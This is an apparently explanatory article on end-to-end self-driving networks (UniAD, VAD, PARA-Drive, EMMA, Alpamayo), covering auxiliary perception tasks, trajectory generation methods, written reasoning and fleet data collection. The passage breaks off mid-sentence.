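KE:SAI's policy learned to map the road and locate other road users before it learned to plan. Many end-to-end networks have such outputs in addition to a trajectory, partly because the driver's actions alone provide little to learn from. nuScenes, a public driving dataset, contains 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, labeled twice per second. A typical planning target is the car's position at six moments over the next three seconds, so six camera images come with just 12 numbers. If the driver slowed down, the 12 numbers don't identify what in the images made them do so. The dataset also includes 1.4 million 3D boxes around objects, or about 35 for each labeled moment. Each box has a position, size, heading and category, so a network trained to reproduce the boxes has hundreds more numbers to learn from at each moment.

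A trajectory alone also gives an engineer little to inspect. It shows that the car is about to brake, but not whether the network has falsely detected a pedestrian or expects a parked car to pull out. Early end-to-end networks without perception and prediction tasks were hard to interpret and train, according to *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025).

### How UniAD works

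*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) presented UniAD, a network that tracks road users, maps the road, predicts what will happen next and plans a trajectory. The paper argued that designers should choose and arrange the earlier tasks by how much they help planning.

UniAD first converts the images from six cameras into a bird's-eye view. In a camera image, two cars can appear side by side although one is 40 meters behind the other. The bird's-eye view shows this distance, which affects where the ego vehicle can go. The view is a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a meter wide, and extends about 51 meters from the vehicle in every direction. Each cell holds 256 numbers, called features, whose meaning the network learns in training.

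The later stages extract information from this grid with queries. A query is a list of 256 numbers that represents one thing in the scene, such as a particular car. In the basic form of this operation, known as attention, the network compares a query q with a key kⱼ from each location j, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information vⱼ from all locations:

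wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(q · kₗ)

result = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ

If a query matches the cells covered by a van much better than any other cells, the result consists almost entirely of information about the van. The network updates the query with this result. Queries can also draw information from one another in the same way.

UniAD has five stages, each with its own training loss:

| Stage | Output | Loss |
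|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A 3D box for each road user, with an identity that persists over time | 2 × category error + 0.25 × box error |
| Mapping | Lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area | 2 × category error + 0.25 × box error + 2 × each of two overlap errors |
| Motion | Six possible paths for each road user over six seconds | 0.5 × error in the paths' scores + 0.5 × error in the paths |
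| Occupancy | The cells each road user will cover over two seconds | 5 × error per cell + 1 × overlap error |
| Planning | Six positions of the ego vehicle over three seconds | 1 × distance from the human's path + 2.5 × collision penalty |

Once a tracking query has detected a car, it carries over to the next frame, while other queries detect new arrivals. UniAD drops a track only after two seconds of low confidence, so a car that briefly disappears behind a bus keeps its identity. In the motion stage, the queries for road users exchange information with one another and with the map queries. One query represents the ego vehicle, so the predictions can account for its likely movements.

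The planner combines the ego vehicle's query with a command to turn left, turn right or keep going forward. It then consults the bird's-eye view once more and outputs the six positions. The collision penalty measures how much the ego vehicle's box would overlap with other road users:

penalty = overlap(0) + 0.4 × overlap(0.5) + 0.1 × overlap(1)

The number in parentheses is how many meters the program adds to the length and width of the ego vehicle's box. A near miss therefore adds a smaller penalty than a collision. When UniAD is driving, a separate optimization shifts the planned positions away from cells that the occupancy stage predicts will be occupied.

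Hu and colleagues trained the network in two phases, starting from the weights of an existing detection network. The first phase consisted of six passes through the data, and the second of 20:

L₁ = L_track + L_map

L₂ = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan

To save memory, UniAD's training froze the image layers in both phases and the conversion to a bird's-eye view in the second. Planning errors could therefore change how UniAD used the bird's-eye view but not how it produced that view, so in this respect its training was only partly end-to-end.

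### Whether each task helps planning

To test what the tasks contribute, Hu and colleagues trained versions of UniAD with some stages missing and evaluated them open-loop on nuScenes. A plan counts as a collision if it overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. A later section covers the flaws of nuScenes as a planning benchmark.

| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Collisions |
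|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks, as separate outputs from shared features | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Tracking, mapping and motion feed into planning | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| The same, plus occupancy | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

Adding the tasks as separate outputs made planning slightly worse. Passing information from stage to stage improved it, and most of the drop in collisions came with the occupancy stage. Some of that drop may be due to the optimization that moves the finished plan away from occupied cells. In a separate test, this optimization cut the average collision rate from 0.73 to 0.53 percent but moved the plans slightly further from the human's path. The versions in the table also don't isolate the effect of tracking, mapping or motion prediction on planning.

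On a data-center graphics processor, the extra stages slowed the network from 4.2 frames per second with detection alone to 1.8 for the full system. At 1.8 frames per second, a car moving at 20 meters per second travels 11 meters between plans.

The outputs did make some failures easier to diagnose. In one scene, UniAD misjudged the size of a trailer that filled the road ahead, and an engineer could see the error from the box it drew. In another, the tracking stage missed two cars, but the planner's attention weights were still high where the cars were. This is good for safety, since the planner can make up for a tracking error, but it also means that the boxes don't show everything that influences the trajectory.

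### Vectors instead of grids

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) kept the bird's-eye-view features but replaced UniAD's dense map and occupancy outputs with vectors. It represents a lane divider as a line through 20 points and another car's future as a predicted path. It has no tracking or occupancy stage.

Vectors make it easy to calculate distances, and Jiang and colleagues used these in three additional training losses. For each planned position at a distance d from the nearest road edge, the first loss is:

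loss = 1 − d if d is less than 1 meter, otherwise 0

A position 0.6 meters from the edge adds 0.4 to the first loss, and one 1.5 meters away adds nothing. The second loss works the same way for other road users, with a margin of 3 meters lengthwise and 1.5 meters sideways. The third penalizes the angle between the car's direction and the lane's.

A version of VAD with a dense map had a collision rate of 0.39 percent, compared with 0.26 percent for a version with a vector map, although both stayed about equally close to the human driver's path. The two map-based losses lowered the rate further, to 0.22 percent. Removing the map queries from the planner's input raised the rate to 0.29 percent, and removing the queries for other road users raised it to 0.26 percent. The map may matter so much because a car that stays in its lane avoids most collisions. VAD produced 4.5 plans per second on a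 consumer graphics card.

### Tasks in parallel

*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) started with UniAD and changed the connections between its stages. It also corrected errors in how earlier work had counted collisions. Under the corrected scoring, UniAD's final optimization did more harm than good, because it produced zigzag paths near groups of objects. Removing both this optimization and the link from the map to motion prediction reduced the collision rate from 0.40 to 0.13 percent.

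They then removed the remaining links, so that every task, including planning, used only the bird's-eye-view features and no other task's results. To find out which tasks still mattered, they left them out of training one at a time:

| Tasks trained alongside planning | Collisions | Off the road | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, motion and occupancy | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| No map | 0.16% | 0.71% | 3.03% |
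| No occupancy | 0.64% | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| No motion | 0.60% | 4.05% | 4.49% |
| No occupancy, but planner uses motion queries | 0.14% | 0.38% | 0.82% |

In the first four versions, the planner received no results from the other tasks, so those tasks could help only by improving the shared features during training. Motion and occupancy both describe where other road users will be, yet leaving out either one in the parallel design tripled the collision rate. When the planner could use the motion queries directly, it did well without the occupancy task. The map task did not reduce collisions, but without it the planned path left its lane more than twice as often.

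This contradicts Hu and colleagues' finding that separate outputs make planning worse. The two parallel networks differed in several details, so the experiments don't explain the disagreement.

After training, engineers can switch off the perception and prediction tasks or run them less often, since the planner doesn't depend on them. This made PARA-Drive 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. But while the tasks are off, engineers don't have the outputs that would help them understand a bad plan.

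Weng and colleagues also tested which form of information a planner needs when it has no access to the bird's-eye view. Its collision rate was 0.97 percent when it received only the predicted boxes of other road users, and 0.14 percent when it received the queries from which the network had computed those boxes. The boxes evidently leave out much of what the planner can use, which is a common argument against hand-designed interfaces.

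### TransFuser and sparse designs

In TransFuser, one part of the network processes the camera image and another processes a top-down view of the lidar measurements. Transformers pass information between the two at several stages, as Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) describe in *Supplementary Material for TransFuser*. The first version, from 2021, learned only to reproduce the demonstrated path. Alongside planning, the 2022 version also learned to estimate depth, label each pixel, draw a map and detect other vehicles.

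In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, TransFuser sometimes cut a corner while its own map showed the bend accurately. An accurate output is therefore evidence that the shared features contain the information, but not that the planner uses it. In UniAD, by contrast, the planner responded to cars that the tracking stage had missed.

Sparse designs avoid the bird's-eye-view grid. UniAD's grid contains about 10 million numbers at each moment (200 × 200 × 256), many of them for places that don't affect the car. In *DriveTransformer* (Jia et al., 2025), the queries for road users, map elements and the plan draw directly on the sensor features and exchange information in every block of the network. *DriveTransformer* scored 63.5 on the closed-loop Bench2Drive benchmark, so good planning evidently doesn't require a dense grid.

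*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 45.8 for UniAD, 42.4 for VAD and 44.5 for SparseDrive, another sparse design. The choice of vectors, grids or sparse queries thus made little difference to how well these three systems drove. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues replaced only UniAD's planning stage, its score rose to 74.3. The new stage also receives a target point, which may account for some of the gain, but UniAD's queries must already have contained much of the information needed for better driving. ThinkTwice, an earlier system that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* covers, had also shown that the planning stage can limit performance.

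### Three ways to produce a trajectory

UniAD, VAD and PARA-Drive use regression, in which the network directly outputs the coordinates of one trajectory. Regression is fast and simple, but training can pull the output toward an average of several good choices, such as when the road forks.

A scoring planner instead rates a fixed set of candidate trajectories and picks the best. VADv2, for example, learns a probability for every plan in a large vocabulary, according to *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026). If 70 percent of drivers go left at a fork and 30 percent go right, the network can assign those probabilities to a left and a right trajectory without favoring the path between them. However, the car can follow only trajectories in the set.

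*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) compared regression and scoring in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic images. DrivoR, a planner trained on human driving, got 20.7 with regression and 35.7 with scoring. UniAD, which uses regression, got 32.7 in the same test, so the output method is only one of several factors that affect the result.

A larger set of candidates allows finer choices but takes longer to score. SparseDriveV2 shortens this step by scoring paths and speeds separately before combining the best ones. For example, 1,000 paths and 260 speed profiles make 260,000 possible trajectories, but the network can begin by scoring just 1,260 items. With about 260,000 candidate trajectories, SparseDriveV2 reached 89.2 on Bench2Drive. Its best results came from rating candidates only by their similarity to the demonstration, with no separate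 scores for collisions or other criteria.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' planning stage combines regression and scoring. It learns the path by imitation, then rates each candidate speed for collisions, red lights and stop signs. For a stop line at distance d, the training program calculates the braking that a speed v would require:

a = v² / (2d)

A car 25 meters from a red light can stop comfortably from 10 m/s by braking at 2 m/s². From 20 m/s it would need to brake at 8 m/s², which is emergency braking, so the higher speed gets a low rating. On ten routes, adding these ratings to UniAD's original planning stage lowered its score from 45.1 to 40.5. A new planning stage made the intermediate results more useful by giving each rating its own access to the relevant queries, and the score rose to 59.4.

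Diffusion planners start with random numbers and turn them into a plan in several steps. In training, a program mixes a recorded action u with random noise ε:

x = √ᾱ · u + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

The number ᾱ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the original action remains. The network receives x and the scene, and learns to predict the noise ε so that it can be subtracted. Different starting values can lead to different plans, such as passing a parked truck or waiting behind it.

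The policy in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses diffusion to generate pedal and steering commands instead of a trajectory. On Bench2Drive, switching from regression to diffusion raised the score from 67.5 to 70.1, and choosing among several candidates raised it further to 77.9.

DiffusionDrive applies diffusion to trajectories and needs fewer steps because it starts from typical trajectories, called anchors, instead of pure noise. On the hard scenes of NAVSIM v2, a near closed-loop test based on real recordings, it scored 24.2 out of 100, compared with 23.1 for TransFuser, which uses regression. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' scoring method, built on a newer version of TransFuser, reached 38.0 on the same scenes, 6.1 points more than that version alone. The gain came mainly from avoiding collisions, but the car also made less progress.

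### Whether labeled tasks are still worth the cost

Labels for roads and road users are expensive. nuScenes covers only about 5.6 hours of driving, and labeling the 80,000 hours used for Alpamayo 1 at the same density would take about 20 billion boxes. Critics of labeled tasks can also argue that a large enough network will learn from trajectories alone to detect whatever matters for driving, especially if it starts from a vision model pretrained on other images.

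Some recent results support this view. The diffusion policy uses just two cameras and has no perception tasks in its training loss, yet it scored 32 points higher than UniAD after training on the same 1,000 Bench2Drive clips. Even CIL++, the simple regression network its developers started from, scored 59.5, well above UniAD and VAD. Labeled tasks are not necessary for good driving in this simulator, and they cannot make up for a weak planning stage.

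TFv6, which descends from TransFuser and learns perception before planning, had the highest score in Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' comparison, 94.7. SimLingo, which is built on a pretrained vision-language model, scored 85.1. Both learned from a rule-based expert, but TFv6's expert was limited to what the learner's sensors could detect, so the perception labels may not explain the gap. KE:SAI's 2026 recipe still begins with perception.

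*UniTeD* (2026) provides more direct evidence that perception and planning can help each other. Joint training produced better plans than separate training, and using diffusion for perception as well as planning added another 0.7 points on NAVSIM. But both versions had perception labels, so the experiment is stronger evidence for joint training than for paying for labels.

The clearest evidence for the labels themselves is still Weng and colleagues' experiment, but it used only the few hours of driving in nuScenes, and extra training signals should help most when data is scarce. None of these studies ran the test needed to settle the dispute, which is to train the same network with and without labels on increasing amounts of data and then let it drive.

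Cheaper labels could also strengthen the case for adding these outputs. A simulator provides labels for free, and existing networks can label real recordings automatically, although Xu and colleagues warn that automatic labels can be noisy or misaligned and can drift over time. Their paper recommends manual labels for rare and safety-critical scenes and automatic ones for ordinary driving.

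## Adding language models that reason about the scene

A labeled box around a police officer gives the officer's position, size and heading, but not whether the officer is waving the car on or ordering it to stop. Fleets rarely record such scenes, but pictures and descriptions of officers directing traffic are common on the internet. A vision-language model, a network pretrained on huge numbers of images and texts, has probably learned something from them. Engineers make a vision-language-action model by training such a network further on recorded driving until it outputs a trajectory, often after a short written reason for it.

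Developers hope that a language model's general knowledge will cover scenes that driving records lack. Waymo's example of why a car needs this kind of model is an officer giving hand signals at the site of a collision. Written reasons might also reduce causal confusion. When a recording shows that the driver braked, a reason such as "a pedestrian is crossing" identifies what the driver was reacting to.

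### EMMA, which writes its path as text

Waymo's *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts a small version of Google's Gemini to driving. The model receives images from cameras around the car, a command such as "turn left," and the car's recent positions, written as numbers in text. It outputs the planned path as text too. An answer that begins "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01" puts the car 0.83 meters ahead after 0.2 seconds and 1.72 meters ahead after 0.4 seconds, with almost no sideways movement. A five-second path takes 25 such pairs.

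Gemini generates text in small pieces called tokens. If T is the written input, V the images and o₁ to oₙ the output tokens, the probability of a whole answer is:

P(o₁, …, oₙ | T, V) = Πᵢ P(oᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, T, V)

Because this is a probability and not a single value, the model can consider both branches of a fork without averaging them. Hwang and colleagues generated up to 24 paths and chose the one closest, on average, to the others. They wrote the coordinates as ordinary text so that EMMA could reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had already learned. But numbers that are close in value can look unrelated as text. The positions 1.99 and 2.00 meters are a centimeter apart but share no digits. The on-off coding that Pomerleau rejected for ALVINN had a similar problem, since neighboring steering directions had nothing in common.

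EMMA can also output a written explanation before the path. The explanation describes the scene, lists the important road users with their coordinates, describes what they are doing, and ends with a decision such as "Keep speed, then brake." The training examples for these explanations were generated automatically. Existing perception models and Gemini produced the descriptions, and a program derived the decision from the car's recorded speed over the next three seconds.

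The team pretrained the largest version of EMMA on one frame from each of 24 million half-minute recordings, which total about 203,000 hours. The table shows the distance between each model's planned path and the human driver's over five seconds in an open-loop test. For comparison, the team adapted MotionLM and Wayformer, two earlier models that predict how road users will move, as planners.

| Model | Distance |
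|---|---|
| MotionLM | 0.696 m |
| Wayformer | 0.628 m |
| EMMA | 0.681 m |
| EMMA with written reasons | 0.664 m |
| EMMA with extra pretraining | 0.610 m |
| EMMA with extra pretraining and written reasons | 0.543 m |

EMMA used only cameras, while MotionLM received a hand-made road map and the positions of other road users, which came from models with access to lidar and later frames.

General pretraining improved the network's planning on nuScenes. Its path averaged 0.37 meters from the human's when training started from random weights. Starting from Gemini's weights reduced the distance to 0.32 meters, and adding the extra driving data reduced it to 0.29. But Hwang and colleagues note that a planner can handle many nuScenes scenes just by continuing the car's past motion, so the gain is weak evidence that pretraining helps in unfamiliar situations.

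The EMMA paper also lists the model's limits. EMMA processed at most four frames at a time and could not use lidar or radar. Its reasons and detected objects were not guaranteed to be consistent with its path. Closed-loop testing would have required expensive simulation of the camera images, and all the results above are open-loop. EMMA was also slow. A faster variant produced three plans per second, but only after the team removed the written reasons and made other changes.

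### Alpamayo's architecture

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that also writes a reason first but doesn't write its path as text. NVIDIA released a version with about 10 billion parameters as Alpamayo 1. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a more precise total of about 11.1 billion, including 7.6 billion in the language backbone and 2.3 billion in the trajectory decoder.

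The backbone, Cosmos-Reason, is a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained further on questions about the physical world, including driving. It processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes the reason. The decoder uses the backbone's internal results for the images, the motion and the reason, so the reason can influence the trajectory.

The trajectory has 64 points, one every 0.1 seconds. For each point, the decoder outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ, the same measure of steering that DAVE-2 used. A program calculates the speed v and heading θ from them:

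vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + 0.1 · aᵢ

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + κᵢ · (0.1 · vᵢ + 0.005 · aᵢ)

The expression in parentheses is the distance covered in 0.1 seconds. NVIDIA chose this form because sensor noise in the recorded positions made training on them less reliable.

The decoder uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion with a simpler formula for mixing the recorded controls u and the noise ε, where t lies between 0 and 1:

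x = t · u + (1 − t) · ε

The network learns to predict u − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded controls. During driving, the decoder starts from pure noise and takes five or ten small steps in the predicted direction. In *Alpamayo-R1*'s timing test, this took about 9 milliseconds, while generating the same trajectory token by token took 222 milliseconds.

### Linking decisions to causes

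The full training data contains 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. NVIDIA annotated 700,000 short video segments with what it calls a chain of causation, an explanation that links the driver's decision to its cause.

*Alpamayo-R1* criticizes earlier datasets for vague reasons, such as advice to be cautious, and for irrelevant ones, such as sunny weather. Some reasons cited events that had not happened yet, because the annotators had watched the whole clip. NVIDIA's procedure guards against this by splitting each clip at a keyframe, usually half a second before the car changes its behavior. An annotator first watches only the two seconds before the keyframe and marks everything that might affect the driver. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a list of 15, and writes a reason that uses only the causes marked in the first step. The rules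 favor the most immediate cause, so if the car stops behind another car at a red light, the reason is the other car.

People labeled or checked about a tenth of the data. Models such as GPT-5 labeled the rest, following similar steps. Neither the annotators nor the models had access to the driver's thoughts, so the reasons in the labels are plausible reconstructions.

Training first teaches the model to output trajectories, then to write reasons, and finally uses reinforcement learning to improve both.

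### Whether written reasons improve driving

To isolate the effect of the reasons, NVIDIA trained otherwise identical models to output a trajectory alone, a trajectory after a short list of maneuvers (such as "gentle decelerate"), or a trajectory after a full reason. Each model generated six trajectories, and the table gives the average distance between the closest one and the human's path over six seconds.

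| Model and test | Trajectory only | With maneuvers | With full reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| 3 billion parameters, no route | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| 0.5 billion parameters, with route | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| The same, on difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

Full reasons improved the results in every row, from 2 percent to 13 percent, with the largest gain on difficult scenes. About half of that 13 percent gain came from naming the maneuvers, which does little more than roughly describe the trajectory.

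EMMA's results show a similar pattern. Generating reasons improved its planning by 6.7 percent on Waymo's internal data. Stating the driving decision alone improved planning by 3.0 percent, and listing the important road users improved it by 1.5 percent, but describing the weather and the road did not improve it.

Closed-loop evidence is more limited. NVIDIA ran Alpamayo-R1 and a trajectory-only model through 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim. The car left the road in 11 percent of scenes with Alpamayo-R1, compared with 17 percent with the trajectory-only model, a difference larger than the reported margins of two to three points. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent. NVIDIA describes this as a 25 percent reduction, but in 75 scenes it amounts to about one scene, well within the margin of error. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50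 kilometers, but when NVIDIA counted only the close encounters for which the car was responsible, the distance barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometers.

Writing out a reason also slows planning. On a workstation graphics processor, Alpamayo-R1 took 29 milliseconds to produce a plan without a reason and 99 milliseconds with a 40-token reason.

### Whether the reason matches the action

NVIDIA automatically checked whether the maneuver described in each reason matched the trajectory that followed. Before reinforcement learning, they matched in only 62 percent of cases. At one stop sign, the written plan was to stop and then drive on, but the trajectory ended halfway and never resumed.

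When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for good reasons, as graded by another AI model, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of trajectories that matched the reasons fell to 53 percent. Adding a reward for consistency raised the share to 85 percent. About one reason in seven still didn't match, which is a serious problem for an engineer using the reasons to find out why a car made a mistake.

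Even a perfect match would not prove that the reason influenced the trajectory, since the model could derive each from the images independently. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tests this more directly by replacing Alpamayo's reason with a different text, leaving the images unchanged, and comparing the resulting trajectories. As a check, it replaces the reason with an identical copy, which leaves the trajectory exactly the same, so any change under a different text must come from the text.

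EMMA provides indirect evidence that the reason may not need to influence the path. It made no significant difference whether the trained model wrote the reason before or after the path. A reason written afterward cannot affect the path, so most of the benefit probably came from learning to produce reasons during training. If that also holds for other models, a car could skip writing reasons while driving and keep most of the benefit. Hwang and colleagues suggest writing the path first and stopping there when time is short.

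### A small policy without language

The 68-million-parameter policy from KE:SAI outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim without a language model and with about 1/160 as many parameters as Alpamayo 1. On Bench2Drive, TFv6, which also has no language model, scored about ten points higher than the language-based SimLingo.

These comparisons show that a policy can do well in current closed-loop tests without general knowledge or written reasons. The systems also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparisons don't rule out a benefit from language. The tests may also miss the situations that developers want language models to handle. In NVIDIA's 2025 evaluation, AlpaSim counted road departures and close encounters, so a car that ignored an officer's signal would be penalized only if it also left the road or came too close to someone.

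Making the language model larger has so far brought modest gains. Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026, has a backbone of 32 billion parameters and a decoder of 2 billion, and accepts images from up to seven cameras. On 913 AlpaSim scenes, NVIDIA reports a score of 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, so the ranges overlap. In an open-loop test on difficult scenes, its distance from the human's path was 0.911 meters, compared with 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5.

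### How companies use these models

A model with 34 billion parameters is too large to run in a car, so its main uses are offline. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests distillation as the first use. The large model, called the teacher, produces trajectories, reasons or internal features for recorded scenes, and a smaller student model trains to reproduce them. Waymo also uses teacher and student models to reduce onboard computation.

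NVIDIA also recommends Alpamayo 2 Super for finding interesting scenes, labeling them and evaluating smaller models. Its written reasoning for 8,000 internal clips scored 0.652 for similarity to that of human experts, compared with 0.450 for Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model of about the same size. The remaining differences from the experts' reasoning matter because a model trained on these labels also learns their mistakes. On NVIDIA's own benchmark for reasoning about driving scenes, however, the general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super 0.433, so a general model may be a strong alternative for offline labeling, where speed matters less.

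In November 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model designed to run in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) says the model has 2 billion parameters and writes a reason only when the situation calls for one, which saves computation in routine driving. An automatically generated summary on the same page gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds between camera image and trajectory on NVIDIA's in-car computer. At 20 meters per second, the car travels three to four meters in that time.

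## Collecting driving data from a fleet and finding rare scenes

Language models are one way to cover scenes that driving records lack, and recording far more driving is another. Suppose an event, such as a mattress falling off the car ahead, happens once in a million miles. A test car that drives 100,000 miles a year would encounter it about once a decade, while a million customer cars that each drive 30 miles a day would together encounter it about thirty times a day.

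Uploading all the video from 30 million miles of driving to find those thirty moments would be impractical, so software in the car has to choose a few seconds to keep. Even a good detector will save mostly useless clips. If it detects every falling mattress but also raises a false alarm once every 10,000 miles, it will save 30 useful clips a day and 3,000 useless ones.

### The data engine

Engineers call this process a data engine or data flywheel. A company releases a policy to its fleet, detects situations the policy handles poorly, and requests similar clips from the cars. It then labels the clips, retrains the network and releases the new version. The new version handles other situations poorly, so the company repeats the process.

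Bojarski and colleagues on NVIDIA's PilotNet team documented a version of this loop for the team's own fleet of recording cars. The cars drove in the United States, Japan and Europe on routes chosen for variety, so people decided what to record, rather than triggers in the cars. Labelers cut the video into clips by maneuver and marked the type and condition of the road. A trained PilotNet then processed the new clips, and the most experienced labelers checked those where its path differed greatly from the label. The team had found that a few mislabeled clips of critical moments could cause unexpected failures. They added new data in small batches, trained a preliminary network each time and compared it with the previous version. If the results got worse, they examined the new clips to find out why.

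The same team went through the loop quickly before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017. They had trained the network on recordings of the demonstration course made during unusually rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane when the organizers changed the fences and banners around the course. The team recorded the course again under the new conditions and retrained the network on site, and the car then drove well throughout the event. This fix depended on someone noticing the problems and applied only to that course.

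Retraining on failures can also make a policy worse. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared open-loop retraining with closed-loop retraining, which works on failures that appear while the model is driving. In closed-loop tests of a model called AutoVLA, open-loop retraining raised the rate of pedestrian collisions from 0.356 to 0.749, while closed-loop retraining lowered it to 0.123. The share of scenarios that the model passed safely fell from 0.595 to 0.227 with open-loop retraining and rose to 0.785 with closed-loop retraining. Another model in the study followed a different pattern, so open-loop retraining isn't always harmful. But a company that checked only how well its model fit the new clips could release a more dangerous car.

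### Deciding what to save

The simplest trigger for saving data is a takeover. When a driver brakes or grabs the wheel while the policy is in control, the car saves the seconds before and after. This takes almost no extra work, and a takeover often indicates a real mistake by the policy. But people also take over to park or because they have changed their minds about where to go, and many small mistakes don't prompt them to take over.

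Software can also look for the policy's mistakes while a human is driving. In shadow mode, the policy plans a trajectory that the car does not follow. The software compares this plan with what the driver does next and saves the clip if the two differ by more than a set amount. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s² while the planned speed stays constant, the planned and actual positions are six meters apart after two seconds (½ × 3 × 2²). That would exceed a threshold of, say, two meters.

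Shadow mode tests the policy on every mile a human drives, without putting anyone at risk. However, a disagreement doesn't show whether the driver or the policy was right, and many disagreements are harmless, as they were in DAVE's test frames. The comparison is also open-loop, so it misses the situations that the policy's own errors would lead to.

For a scene that engineers can name, such as a bicycle mounted on the back of a car, they can train a small detector and send it to the fleet. For a scene that is hard to name, they can search by example. A network converts each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that clips with similar content get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

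similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A neural network can convert each driving clip into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match. Its value is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. An engineer can use a clip of one failure to retrieve the thousand most similar clips. The search works only if the network represents whatever caused the failure. If it represents a white trailer as sky, the most similar clips may show a lot of sky.

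#### Tesla's triggers and Waymo's critic

Tesla has described its data engine mainly in talks. In June 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, told a computer vision conference that the company had written 221 triggers to collect data for estimating the distance and speed of other vehicles without radar. Tesla collected a million ten-second clips this way, over seven rounds in which the network ran in shadow mode. A Tesla patent application that names Karpathy as inventor describes one kind of trigger. A small classifier uses intermediate results from the network already running in the car to calculate a score for the wanted scene, and the car uploads its sensor data if the score is high enough. Reusing those results means the car doesn't have to process the images twice.

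Both descriptions mainly concern perception. They explain how Tesla can find a scene, but not how it chooses the human driving that its later end-to-end policy copies, or how much each round improves that policy. The claim that Tesla's system drives better because of the fleet's size is an inference. The arithmetic at the start of this section supports only the claim that a larger fleet encounters more rare events.

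A driverless car has no driver who could take over or serve as a comparison, so Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to find mistakes in its cars' driving. The Critic examines the millions of miles the fleet travels each week, as well as tens of billions of simulated miles, for unsafe or illegal behavior, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Human engineers then concentrate on the most complex cases. Unlike shadow mode, the Critic evaluates driving that the policy actually did, so it can catch errors that build up over several seconds. But it has to recognize bad driving without a human example of what to do instead. Waymo's description includes no figures on how many mistakes the Critic misses or how often it flags good driving.

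### Deciding whose driving to copy

A fleet's recordings include bad driving. If the speed limit on a street is 50 km/h and the recorded drivers average 56, a policy trained on squared error has its lowest loss at 56, and the training objective doesn't include the limit.

In one example from simulation, the recordings used to train the 2017 branched network contained no examples of stopping at red lights. When Codevilla and colleagues later tested this network in its training town, it ran red lights 83 percent of the time. They then trained a network of the same design on new recordings of a driver that obeyed the lights, and the figure fell only to 71 percent. Their deeper network, CILRS, lowered it to 47 percent, so learning to stop depended on the network's design as well as on having those examples.

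On public roads, bad driving behavior is harder to trace to the training data. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla's engineers had added this behavior as a feature, so a network did not learn it from recordings of human drivers, although many of them do the same.

Companies can keep some bad driving out of their data by choosing who drives. PilotNet's team recorded professional drivers. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used only demonstrations by Waymo's safety drivers and left out every mile the software had driven. They took 30-second segments from nearly six million drives, then removed invalid data and duplicates.

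Strict filtering removes useful examples along with the imperfect driving that produced them. PilotNet's drivers typically strayed from the lane center with a standard deviation of 20 centimeters. Because the label was the lane center rather than the driver's own path, these deviations gave the network real images from an off-center car, paired with a path back to the middle.

Cars also record the other vehicles around them. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks to predict the movements of other road users, but not the path of the Waymo car itself. The networks could still predict that path reasonably well. Ten miles of observed driving were about as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrated driving. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so the ratio may be worse for other sources. Nobody selects the observed drivers, so a policy trained on these recordings learns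 from whoever was nearby.

### Deciding which scenes to add

Most driving consists of staying in a lane. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) sorted 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings by maneuver. Lane keeping accounted for 91.8 percent, turns for 5.2 percent and lane changes for 3 percent, or about 250 hours.

Xu and colleagues propose ranking scenes by a weighted sum:

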